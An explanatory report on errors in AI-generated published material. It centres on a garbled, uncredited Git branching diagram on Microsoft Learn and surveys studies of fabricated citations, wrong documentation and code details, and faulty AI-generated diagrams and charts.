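# Unchecked AI-generated content in published material: how errors get through, and what review and disclosure can do

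## Unchecked AI content, and the garbled diagram Microsoft published

AI-generated content is text, code or images that a generative model produced wholly or partly, even if a person later edited them. Text and code usually come from a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Pictures come from an image generator, which works from a written description or another picture. Organisations use both to make documentation, reports, articles and graphics, and some of that material is published with errors that a careful reader would have caught. Content is unchecked if an organisation publishes it before anyone has compared its claims with sources, data or the thing it describes. Someone may have read it and even tidied the wording, but without such a comparison they can only judge whether it looks right.

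In February 2026 programmers noticed an example of unchecked AI content on Microsoft Learn, the site where Microsoft publishes technical documentation and training courses. It was a single garbled diagram in a lesson, and as far as anyone knows it did little harm. But the case is unusually well documented. The record includes the original diagram, the complaint, a reply from a Microsoft vice president and the company's written rules for publishing AI content.

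### The copied diagram

The lesson is part of Microsoft's *Introduction to GitHub*, a course for beginners, including students, whose only prerequisite is a GitHub account. GitHub is a Microsoft-owned service where people store software projects and work on them together. It builds on Git, a program that records the successive versions of a project's files. A branch in Git is a separate line of work within a project, where a programmer can make changes without disturbing anyone else. When the work is ready, the programmer merges the branch into another one, which adds the changes to that branch. Microsoft's *Understand Git history* describes the usual case, in which a branch holding a finished feature is merged into the main branch.

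Teams need rules about what merges into what, and the software engineer Vincent Driessen proposed a set of them in an article called *A successful Git branching model*. Driessen (2010) kept one branch, master, for code that is fit to release, and another, develop, for work towards the next version. A feature branch starts from develop and must go back into develop. A release branch, for the last fixes before a new version, also starts from develop but must end up in both. Driessen counted every merge into master as a new release by definition, so strictly that a script could in theory install the result on the live servers at once. His diagram shows all this as coloured lanes with arrows between them, and the direction of an arrow is the rule. Turn one round, or run it into the wrong lane, and a beginner who follows it may put half-finished work in front of customers. (None of the press coverage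 reported anyone doing so.)

The diagram on Microsoft Learn had roughly the same layout as Driessen's. In Driessen's *Git branching model*, the printable version of the diagram, one label reads "Bugfixes from rel. branch may be continuously merged back into develop". In the copy, the bugfixes were "continvoucly morged". PC Gamer's *Microsoft uses plagiarized AI slop flowchart to explain how Github works* also lists "featue" for "feature", a vertical axis labelled "Tim" instead of "Time", and stark black where Driessen had used light grey to keep the drawing simple. Hackaday's *Microsoft uses plagiarized AI slop flowchart to explain how Git works* (2026) identifies added or altered arrows. One of the two feature branches was missing, although the label above still said "feature branches".

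An image generator very likely made the copy. Misspelt words in neat lettering and arrows that lead nowhere sensible are common faults of generated diagrams, and a person copying by hand would have little reason to produce either. This is still an inference, because nobody has published the tool or the instructions, and Driessen himself wrote "apparently".

Driessen (2026) learned of the copy when people who recognised his work began tagging him on Bluesky, a social network, and Hacker News, a forum for programmers. By 16 February he was joking about it, and two days later he wrote about it at length. He objected to the lack of care and the decision to "run it through a machine to wash off the fingerprints". He had never minded others using the diagram, and had published the source file so that they could build on it. He asked for a link and a credit, and wanted to know how the page was made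 and why nobody seemed to have proofread a document that many developers learn from.

Microsoft took the picture down within days. Scott Hanselman, its vice president for the developer community, said on Bluesky that an "overzealous vendor" (an outside contractor) seemed to have created it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft caught plagiarizing graphics with AI slop*. He promised a post-mortem and spoke of the need for guidelines and guard rails. He also said that 300,000 people work at the company, that everything there was moving very fast, and that such things are sometimes a systemic problem and sometimes one person's mistake.

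A post-mortem would have settled which of those it was, but Microsoft does not appear to have published one by December 2026. If the vendor account is right, we know who made the picture but not why Microsoft put it on its own site, which is the more interesting question. By late May 2026 the lesson, *Components of the GitHub flow*, showed Driessen's original diagram with his name and the title of his article underneath.

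### Microsoft's written rules

Microsoft had rules for this sort of material, set out in *Our principles for using AI-generated and machine-translated content on Microsoft Learn*. In the April 2026 version, Microsoft acknowledges that AI-generated content is not always accurate and commits to testing and reviewing it before publication. Under the rules, an author plans the article, uses AI to generate part of it, then reviews everything the AI produced and revises it as needed. The author also tests all AI-generated code, by hand or with an automated process. Any article that contains AI-generated content ends with a statement disclosing it.

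After the author's review, every article must pass a validation process, which Microsoft describes as a check for formatting errors and for appropriate and inclusive language. Nothing in that description would catch a false statement, so accuracy depends on the author, who also requested the AI draft. Running a faulty code example will often reveal the error, but the author has no similar test for a diagram with an arrow pointing the wrong way.

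Microsoft also introduces the principles as covering "text and code examples" and does not mention images, such as the diagram in this case. The scope was very probably the same in February, because the versions online in October 2025 and on 6 April 2026 both have it, although Microsoft reworded the opening in between. Microsoft was already promising author review in January 2024. Virtualization Review (2024) described a post from that month on Microsoft's developer blogs that ended with an "AI-assisted content" label. The label stated that "an author reviewed and revised the content as needed" and linked to Microsoft's principles for AI-generated content.

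Other parts of Microsoft do have AI rules that cover images. Microsoft's *MSN AI content policy* asks outside publishers whose work appears on its news portal to visibly disclose AI-generated images, audio and video, and to name the human accountable for the piece in a byline. Microsoft also requires volunteers who answer questions on its Q&A forum to name any AI service they use and check its answer. Contributors to either site therefore had clearer instructions about disclosure than someone supplying a diagram for a Microsoft course.

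Outsiders can only guess how the picture got past the rules. Hackaday concluded that whoever posted it did not bother to check, or that no human was involved at all. Someone may also have looked at the page, seen a plausible flowchart and moved on. Or the vendor may never have seen the principles, or may have read them as not covering graphics. These explanations call for different fixes, and the handling of vendors' work is discussed under review procedures.

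Rules that rely on authors to review their work also require enough authors to do it. In *Goodbye, Microsoft*, Randolph (2026) described leaving the company in October 2026 after being responsible for all its documentation for SQL Server, a database product. Randolph had seen colleagues lose their jobs, including some on the same team, and had been required to use language-model tools. This is one person's account of a different part of the documentation, and it is not evidence about the Git diagram. But it suggests that the principles rely heavily on author review at a time when fewer people may be available to do it.

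### Three separate failures

Complaints about the diagram tended to use the word "slop" for several problems at once: the content was wrong, its origin was hidden, and it used another person's work without credit. Each problem has its own remedy, which does little for the others.

Content is accurate if it matches what it describes, in this case the rules for merging branches. The remedy for inaccuracy is review by someone who can change the content or stop it before publication. Anyone who compared Microsoft's diagram with Driessen's article would have found the incorrect arrows, and spotting the misspellings required no expertise.

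Provenance means where content came from and what happened to it before it reached the reader, including whether AI made or altered it. None of the published accounts mentions a notice on the lesson saying that AI had produced the picture. Disclosure is a statement telling readers that the publisher used AI, and sometimes how. A provenance mark gives software similar information in machine-readable form, either alongside the file or inside it. Either might have made a reader more cautious, but neither would have corrected the errors in the diagram.

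Attribution is credit to the people whose work the content draws on. Driessen's printable diagram bears his name, the address of his article and a Creative Commons BY-SA licence, which lets anyone copy or adapt the work if they credit him and share their version under the same terms. Hackaday observed that Microsoft only had to ask him, but under the licence Microsoft could have used his correct diagram without asking, as long as it credited him.

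The credit may have been lost in one of two ways. Driessen supposed that someone had fed his diagram to an image generator, in which case that person knew there was a source and left it out. Hackaday raised another possibility, that the diagram was in the generator's training data and the tool reproduced it closely. A vendor who had only asked for a Git flowchart might then not have known there was anyone to credit. A reviewer who knew the subject could still have spotted the resemblance, as plenty of readers did, but that takes some luck, because the original has to be famous.

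Fixing any one of the diagram's failures would have left others in place. An "AI-assisted" label would have left the arrows wrong and Driessen unnamed. Crediting Driessen under the garbled version would arguably have been worse than not crediting him, since it would have attributed to him mistakes he never made. If someone had corrected the spelling and the arrows, the lesson would have taught Git properly, but the picture would still have been uncredited and its origin undeclared, and quite possibly it would still be there. Driessen worries about such cases. People caught this copy because his diagram was well known and the copy was visibly bad, but he expects that less famous work, better disguised, will go unrecognised. Here, the visible errors exposed the missing credit and disclosure, and readers lose that warning when an image generator can spell.

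### From commission to correction

Mistakes can happen before any software is involved, when someone decides what a page needs, who will make it and what they will work from. For example, someone may order a new picture although a correct one is free to use. Commissioning can also divide responsibility among several organizations. The course that contained the diagram appeared under the Microsoft Learn name, but Microsoft tells learners at the end that GitHub, its subsidiary, maintains the content. If Hanselman's account is right, a vendor made the diagram. Which of them was supposed to check it last is not public.

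The characteristic danger of the next stage, generation, is that the output looks finished even when it contains errors. A human draft with as many mistakes would usually look rough. A language model, for example, can produce a perfectly formatted citation of a work that does not exist.

Someone may then review the result. Verification, the part of review that matters most for accuracy, tests a claim against something outside the draft, such as a source, a dataset or a running program. Proofreading for tone and grammar is review without verification, and so is most of what Microsoft calls validation. The catch rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer or checking tool finds, so a reviewer who finds 15 of the 20 errors in a report has a catch rate of 75 per cent. A false alarm is a correct item that the reviewer flags as wrong. False alarms also take time, because someone has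 to look into each one. Reviewers of machine output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces with less scrutiny than it needs.

At publication, the five errors that the reviewer missed become escaped errors, and it falls to readers to find them. Whether they do depends on who they are. People taking a beginners' course on GitHub to learn how branches merge cannot be expected to notice that an arrow is backwards. The people who raised the alarm over the Git diagram already knew the original.

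Correction is the last stage. The GitHub course has a form for reporting mistakes, and a staff member sorts the requests. The complaint about the diagram spread through social media instead, and Microsoft then acted quickly. However, PC Gamer noticed that the lesson included no notice that the diagram had been replaced, or why. Learners who had already studied the old diagram or saved a copy could not tell from the page that it was wrong.

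## How AI-written text comes to contain false statements, and how many reach print

A language model predicts text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The probabilities come from training, during which developers adjust the model until it predicts a vast collection of existing writing well. No step in this cycle involves looking anything up. The model produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, and the false ones can be just as fluent.

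### References to works that do not exist

Suppose a model has produced a claim about a surgical technique and has begun a reference to support it. The surnames of surgeons who publish on the technique are likely continuations, so one of them appears. After the surname comes a plausible year, then a title made of the words that such titles usually contain, then a journal in the field with a volume number in the right range. The probability of the whole reference is the product of the steps, where the bar means "given":

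p(author) × p(year | author) × p(title | author, year) × p(journal | author, year, title) × …

No factor in this product represents whether the work exists. A famous work's reference appears so often in the training text that the correct details are the most likely continuation at every step. If the work is obscure, or if no work supports the claim, many continuations are about equally likely, and the result can be a combination of details that matches no published work, which researchers call a hallucination.

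Quotations go wrong in the same way. A judge's name and a legal topic make certain phrasings likely, and the model generates the quotation marks around them as it does any other token. It can also invent program options, the words a user adds to a command to change what it does. Programmers name these so consistently that "--output-format" is a likely continuation in the manual of almost any program that writes files, whether or not the program has that option.

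A model could in principle answer "no source found", but models rarely do. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) links this to how developers evaluate models, since many tests score an answer higher than a refusal.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives examples of false references in papers published at computational linguistics conferences. One cites an article called "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", with three named authors, a real journal and the pages 1–15. The article does not exist, and the link attached to the title leads to an unrelated paper. Another reference has an identifier ending in 12345, which belongs to someone else's work.

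With web search, the model outputs a query, a search engine runs it, and the software adds the results to the text that the model continues. If the results contain the right reference, copying it becomes by far the most likely continuation. But the search may return nothing useful or the wrong paper, and a page that gives the title and authors may lack the volume and page numbers. The model then fills in the missing details as it would without search. Even when the results contain the right record, the model may still copy it inaccurately.

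### Real works with wrong details

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured the errors that AI models make in references when they can search the web. BibTeX is a plain-text format that stores a reference as labelled fields, such as author, title and year. The researchers chose 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) each paper's title and first one or two authors, and asked for the BibTeX entry. They then compared nine fields of each entry with bibliographic databases, allowing for papers that exist in several versions.

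The models got 83.6 per cent of the fields right, but only 50.9 per cent of the entries were correct in every field. Search helps, since the 13 models tested without it in GhostCite, a 2026 study discussed under automatic checks, fabricated between 14 and 95 per cent of their references. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

How well known a paper was affected accuracy more than its subject or the choice of model did. The models got 92.7 per cent of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0 per cent for rarely cited ones, and 65.0 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too new to be in the training text. Accuracy fell furthest for page numbers, from 93.2 per cent for the highly cited papers to 41.4 per cent for the recent ones. All three models ran a search for more than 97 per cent of the recent papers, so a failure to search does not explain the drop.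 Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell whether a given field came from a search result or from training, because the companies' search tools do not show this.

Most of the errors were fairly harmless. Of all the fields, 10.1 per cent were missing, 3.5 per cent were partly right, 1.8 per cent had no traceable source and 1.0 per cent came from a different paper. Of the 1,372 faulty entries, 895 had only one or two bad fields, often a missing issue number or a slightly altered title. In the worst cases, the model described the wrong paper altogether, and several fields tended to be wrong together. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) was also wrong 98 per cent of the time. Only 14 entries had three or more fields from another paper.

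This test was unlikely to produce an invented work, because every request named a real one. The risk is larger when someone asks a model for "a source for this claim." An invented paper is also a more serious error than a wrong page number, because it supports nothing, whereas a reader can usually still find a real paper when the page number is wrong.

Wrong details are also much easier to repair than entries that describe the wrong paper. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that fetches the publisher's record for a paper without involving a model, and had each model use that record to revise its first attempt. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent, and only 0.8 per cent of previously correct fields became wrong. When the models had to search and consult the tool in a single pass, 4.8 per cent of previously correct fields became wrong. The tool repaired few of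 the entries that described the wrong paper. Newer models have since replaced all three tested, so the rates may well have improved.

### Software documentation

In software manuals, too, AI invents features less often than it describes real ones wrongly. *DoGBench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task in many steps, on writing user documentation for existing software. The agents invented features, such as options or web addresses that the software does not have, in 6.1 per cent of their submissions, and described real features wrongly in 36.6 per cent.

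One of the wrong descriptions concerned Helm, a program that installs and upgrades applications on clusters of servers. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Helm 4 installs and upgrades applications using a method called Server-Side Apply by default. That is true for new installations, but an application first installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method after an upgrade unless the user switches it. The agent's text explained this further down, but its opening statement gave readers the wrong default. A reviewer who only checked that Server-Side Apply exists would have approved the sentence.

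Many errors of this sort are statements that used to be true. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, write a program of about 60 lines using LangChain, a library of ready-made code that its developers often reorganise. The program did not run because three of its import statements, the lines that load parts of a library, used the locations of those parts from before the developers moved them.

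Majdoub and colleagues found 228 import errors in 84 of 100 programs written by models including Mistral and DeepSeek. The most common error, with 93 cases, was importing a real component from the wrong location, and only 28 errors involved invented components. The 84 per cent figure can't be generalised to all software, because the researchers deliberately chose fast-changing libraries and also counted superfluous imports, which do no damage. On a further 300 tasks, they judged 81 per cent of GPT-5's programs correct. When they supplied current documentation and added an automatic checking step, that rose to 85 per cent, and library errors fell from 168 to 104. As with references, looking things up reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

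AI models also make mistakes with parameters, the values that a program passes to a function. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which draws on project histories, conversations with AI tools and interviews with developers, lists 32 cases in which AI-generated code called the right function with the wrong parameters, and 36 in which it called the wrong function. One developer first suspected a wrong data type in a call to "selectRelevantChunks", then realised that the program needed "selectChunks". The paper classifies such cases separately from calls to functions that do not exist. Wrong parameters may occur when a model mixes the conventions of two libraries that do similar jobs.

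Some code does not run. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), language models wrote 147 small research projects, each with scripts and a paper. Of the first versions, 107 (73 per cent) ran from start to finish and produced the paper. The share rose to 79 per cent after two rounds of feedback, but two rounds of revision without feedback gave 80 per cent. One model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote 16 of the 17 projects that never ran in any round.

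Reading the code often misses such failures, which running it exposes at once. For *SCCGBench* (2026), two people judged whether each of 100 pieces of generated code for calling web services would run. They agreed closely with each other but overestimated how much of the code would run. Their agreement with the actual test results was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

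A model has its best chance of being accurate when it documents a program's code, because it has access to the code it is describing. In *Remember Your Trace*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026) had several systems document 20 Python projects and measured the share of claims that the code supported. The share was 81.5 per cent for DeepWiki, a commercial service, and 84.5 per cent for the overview file that Anthropic's Claude Code generates. Their own system reached 98.3 per cent, partly by comparing each new page with the pages already written. In the existing systems, about 13 per cent of the pairs of documents on connected parts of a project contradicted each other. Another language model did the scoring, so these figures contain some errors.

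The accuracy of AI-written text can depend heavily on the information available to the model. In *DocAgent* (2025), a chat model wrote documentation for code. When it received only a snippet of the code, 61 per cent of its references to other parts of the project pointed to something real, compared with 96 per cent when the same model was used inside a system that could look up those parts.

### Drafts written from source documents

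A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first file an application with the Food and Drug Administration that includes summaries of the laboratory and animal studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) used AutoIND, a product built on GPT-4 Turbo, to redraft these summaries for two old applications by the drug company Takeda. For one application, the software drew on 61 study reports totaling 18,870 pages and took 3.7 hours. The researchers estimated that human writers would have taken about 100 hours.

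Even though the model had the sources this time, its drafts contained false statements. One gave the onset of an effect as 11 hours instead of 7, and another turned a decrease into an increase. The drafts also described a dose-response relationship where there was none, and adverse effects that the studies had not reported. They gave a NOAEL (the highest dose at which researchers see no adverse effect) for in vitro experiments, which use cells or tissue outside a living body and have no such value.

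Omissions may have been the larger problem. About 35 per cent of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design, such as the number of animals in each group, and every summary that required an analysis of the dose formulation left it out. Yet the drafts were three to five times as long as those written by experts. An assessor gave them at least 89 per cent for correctness but much less for completeness, including 32 per cent for one toxicology section.

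Eser and colleagues nevertheless report no critical regulatory errors, meaning errors likely to change how a regulator reads the evidence. This seems inconsistent with their own definition, which gives a wrongly attributed NOAEL and a missing dose-formulation analysis as examples. Perhaps the assessor thought these cases would not mislead anyone. But only one person assessed the drafts, and most of the team came from Takeda and from Weave, the company that sells AutoIND. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. The list of errors is more informative than the verdict, and reviewers could reasonably look for the same kinds of mistake in newer drafts, though they may find fewer.

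### How many fabricated references reach print

These errors are all in drafts, which someone may still correct. To count the errors that get through, researchers need a kind of statement they can check by the million, and references are nearly the only candidate. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three servers for preprints, which are papers that authors post before or without journal review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

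The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large scholarly databases and found matches for 95.1 per cent. A language model then removed items that were not academic works, and a second search with cleaned-up titles left 1.54 per cent unmatched. The researchers looked these up in Google Scholar and kept those they still could not verify.

A reference can fail every one of these searches and still be genuine, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles. Instead of judging each case, Zhao and colleagues used the past as a yardstick. The unmatched share had stayed fairly level until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so they took that level as the rate of ordinary failures and subtracted it from later months:

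fabricated references in a month ≈ (unmatched share that month − unmatched share before language models) × references that month

In August 2025 the excess was 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 1.91 per cent on SSRN and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central. This amounts to about 12,700 fabricated references in one month. Almost two thirds of them were in PubMed Central, where the researchers had examined a 10 per cent sample. Assuming that the trend continued to December, they estimate 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025.

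The subtraction works only if ordinary failures stayed constant. If databases had become slower to list new papers, the excess would have grown even without AI. Fairly good evidence suggests that AI accounts for most of the excess. The rise appears in all four collections, which differ in subject and in how the researchers extracted the references. Within arXiv, fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more of the excess (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds across individual papers. The method estimates the number of fabricated references, much as epidemiologists estimate deaths in a heatwave from the number above normal, but it cannot identify which references are fabricated.

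The steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that collect citations automatically. If so, search made each reference less likely to be fabricated but encouraged people to take many more references from AI tools.

Unmatched references are spread thinly across many papers, so a few reckless authors cannot account for the total. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. The typical case is therefore a paper with one or two fabricated references among dozens of real ones, as one would expect if authors accept a batch of suggestions and check only some. Sakai and colleagues found a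 similar pattern in conference papers. They screened 17,842 papers with software, checked the suspicious references by hand, and found at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025. In about two thirds of those papers, the software had flagged only one or two references.

A language model is more likely to produce a name that appears often in its training text, and the names in fabricated references fit this pattern too. The real researchers named in these references had on average 68.8 per cent more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references.

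Most of the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues studied got past arXiv's moderators or survived the steps between preprint and journal publication. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting them, and the researchers obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 the rate of fabricated references in rejected manuscripts was 4.5 times that in accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of the fabricated references still got through. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references were still there.

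Neither figure measures what people could catch if they tried, because arXiv moderators do not set out to check reference lists and few journals appear to do so systematically. The second figure also leaves out any preprints that journals rejected, perhaps in some cases because of their references.

### The Lancet audit and its lower count

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta et al., 2026), a second audit, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central. Where a reference had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main index of biomedical literature, software compared that record with the citation in the paper. A language model filtered out mismatches that were only formatting differences, such as a shortened title. The software then searched four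 databases for the remaining references and classed those it found in none of them as fabricated.

This procedure yielded 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, only one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. For 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and for January and most of February 2026 it was one in 277. Here too, most of the affected papers (91 per cent) contained only one or two. But CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a 2025 article on a urological operation in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, each tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's co-authors works.

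The two audits found the same trend but very different rates. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013 per cent of the references were fabricated. A few months earlier, Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27 per cent, about twenty times as high.

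Which references were checked probably explains much of the gap. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so the Lancet audit could include one only if a person or software had given it another paper's identifier. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23 per cent of references that had no identifier. They describe these as mostly websites, books and reports, but the excluded group would also contain any invented articles without an identifier.

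The audits also used different counting methods. The Lancet team looked for individual cases it could defend, and when three reviewers examined 500 entries, they confirmed 91 per cent of the software's findings. The team did not measure what share of all fabricated references the software caught, so nobody knows how many the filters discarded. An estimate by subtraction includes cases that no one could prove individually. It may also include some real works whose titles a model had garbled beyond recognition, although the matching tolerated small differences. The Lancet count is best read as a minimum. The larger estimate is probably closer to the truth for PubMed Central, but it depends on the baseline and could be far off.

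Neither audit can show who or what produced a given reference. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct among other possible causes. Because medical papers often take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, even the figures for early 2026 mostly reflect papers written in 2025 and the AI models available then.

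### Errors outside the reference list

Both audits check only whether a cited work exists, so they miss citations of a real study for something it never found. Zhao and colleagues consider this fault more common than citing a nonexistent work, and harder to detect because someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim. Their method matches only titles, so it also misses wrong authors, years or page numbers in citations of real works.

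Much published material, including manuals, policy papers, clinical notes and news articles, has no reference list to audit, and no database can confirm its factual claims by matching a title. Zhao and colleagues argue that errors are probably more frequent in such material, since science has indexes, citation rules and several layers of review that other fields lack. Reports by the consultancy Deloitte, covered under the costs of published errors, show that fabricated references occur outside science too. But Zhao and colleagues' argument does not establish how much more frequent errors are, and the rate for references cannot be assumed to hold for other claims. Models may be unusually prone to inventing references, which require exact names and figures that may have appeared in the training data once or never. On the other hand, the agents in *DoGBench* described real features wrongly in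 more than a third of their submissions, and a reference check would not have caught these errors.

Reference checks may become less reliable as fabricated references accumulate. Scholarly search engines create entries for cited works even when they have never found the works themselves, and Zhao and colleagues report a growing number of such entries in Google Scholar for publications that do not exist. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author can copy one in good faith without using AI. The larger audit counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title, so it would have counted a fabricated reference as valid if enough authors had copied it.

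## Why AI-generated diagrams and charts go wrong

An image generator's output is a grid of coloured dots called pixels, and most generators produce it by diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to a vast number of captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. Training reduces an error that is, roughly:

error = average over all pixels of (noise added − noise predicted)²

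To make a picture, the software starts from pure noise. At each step, the model uses the user's description to predict the noise in the picture, and the software subtracts some of it. Broad shapes appear first, and small details such as letters and arrowheads come last. Some newer generators instead predict the picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. *SciFlow-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts Google's Gemini image models in this group.

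An image generator can draw a diagram without any record of what connects to what. A drawing program can store an arrow as a pair of boxes, the one it leaves and the one it enters. In a generated picture, an arrow is only a line that stops near two boxes and has a small triangle at one end. Similarly, a spreadsheet calculates the height of a chart's bar from a number, but an image generator produces a bar and a number that may each look right and still not match.

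Training may do little to correct such mistakes, because they take up so little of the picture. In a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, moving a 20-by-20 arrowhead to the other end of its line changes at most 800 of about a million pixels, less than 0.1 per cent, but reverses the arrow's meaning. Real systems are more complicated, since many work on a compressed version of the picture and get further training afterwards. Two older diffusion models produced poor results, from which Zhang and colleagues similarly concluded that learning to match pixels was enough to produce a coherent layout, but often not enough to produce arrows that join the right boxes in the right direction.

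Letters are small too, and garbled lettering used to be the best-known fault of generated pictures, but developers have worked directly on fixing it. In *TextCanvasBench*, Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues (2026) list some of the published techniques, including special encodings of letter shapes and training on whole paragraphs. They argue that models now need similar training in matching each value to the right label.

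### Counting wrong arrows

A reviewer can check a diagram's arrows by listing them. The example below uses part of Driessen's branching rules, the subject of the diagram that Microsoft published in garbled form. The AI copy in the example is invented. Each entry gives the branch an arrow leaves, the branch it enters, and whether the arrow starts a new branch or merges one into another.

| Original | Copy | Result |
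|---|---|---|
| develop → feature (start) | develop → feature (start) | correct |
| feature → develop (merge) | none | missing |
| develop → release (start) | develop → release (start) | correct |
| release → develop (merge) | release → develop (merge) | correct |
| release → master (merge) | master → release (merge) | reversed |
| none | feature → master (merge) | added |

The copy has three correct arrows, one reversed and one added, and one arrow of the original is missing. Researchers usually summarise such a comparison with three numbers:

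precision = correct arrows ÷ arrows in the copy = 3/5 = 0.6

recall = correct arrows ÷ arrows in the original = 3/5 = 0.6

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.6

A spelling check would find nothing wrong with this copy, because every branch name and label is right. The list of errors is more useful to a reviewer than the total, because the scores don't reflect how much each error matters. The added arrow could do more harm than the other errors, because it sends unfinished features straight to master, where Driessen's rules treat every merge as a new release. The total may also count one mistake twice, since the added arrow may be the missing arrow drawn to the wrong place.

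Zhang and colleagues automated this comparison for 500 diagrams from scientific papers. Their software extracts a list of boxes and arrows from each generated picture and compares it with a list extracted from the paper's own figure. It is not accurate enough to replace a person, since the arrows it extracted from 100 published figures matched human-corrected lists with an F1 of only 0.71. *SciFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models read such figures, lists mistaking the direction of an arrow among the typical errors.

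### Text, data and relations in the 2026 tests

The best image generators now spell well. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues gave nine generators 1,600 descriptions of posters, slides, infographics and other pictures containing text. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 97.7 out of 100 for well-formed letters, while two models from 2024 scored 71.0 and 50.1.

GPT-Image-2 scored only 70.8 for reproducing the complete text, but 99.0 for meaning, which depends largely on whether values, units and labels belong together. It seems unlikely that a picture could lose so much text and keep nearly all its facts. The text score probably understates the model's accuracy, because it also deducts points for extra or repeated words and relies on another model's transcription. The meaning score may overstate it, because the average leaves out pictures that the automatic assessment could not fully judge.

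Weaker models made errors that a proofreader could easily miss. Boogu-Image, which anyone can download, rendered the requested figures of 2.0% and 0.5% but labeled them as inflation instead of GDP growth. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro changed 2 TB of storage to 2 KB, a billionth of the amount. To test whether a text score would detect misplaced labels, the researchers swapped text within 24 correct pictures. The text score changed by 0.2 points, while the score for the affected relations fell by 100.

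AI image generators are more likely to get an infographic's data wrong than its title. *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on 600 infographics, each to be drawn from a description and a table of data. Another model then answered 5,259 yes-or-no questions about the results. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 98 per cent of the checks on titles, but only 86 per cent of those on whether sizes and proportions matched the data. In one case it drew 16 bubbles for 15 websites.

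Nano Banana Pro passed 90 per cent of the checks, but only 49 per cent of its infographics passed every one. Small error rates add up in a picture with many parts. If an infographic had nine checks and an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each, it would pass all nine about 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). The actual share was higher, presumably because errors cluster in the difficult pictures. These results date from January 2026, and newer generators may do better.

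One of those newer generators, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, came first overall among the 11 that *ChartGalaxy++* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested in November. Each generator received a structured list of an infographic's elements, with their grouping and positions. Sunburst scored 86.2 out of 100 for text, 75.4 for grouping and 64.2 for spatial relations. The test measures whether the image keeps the specified layout, so a label could shift enough to lose points without making the chart false. Software did the scoring, so some of the recorded errors may be scoring mistakes.

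The best evidence on how accurately AI-generated diagrams show relations comes from human raters. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Sivia*, studied overview figures, which summarise the method in a machine-learning paper. A language model turned each of 48 papers into a prompt, and an image generator drew two figures per paper. The raters checked ten required relations in each figure, such as which component receives which output. Of the 960 relations, 686 (71.5 per cent) were correct, 185 were wrong, 75 were ambiguous and 14 were missing.

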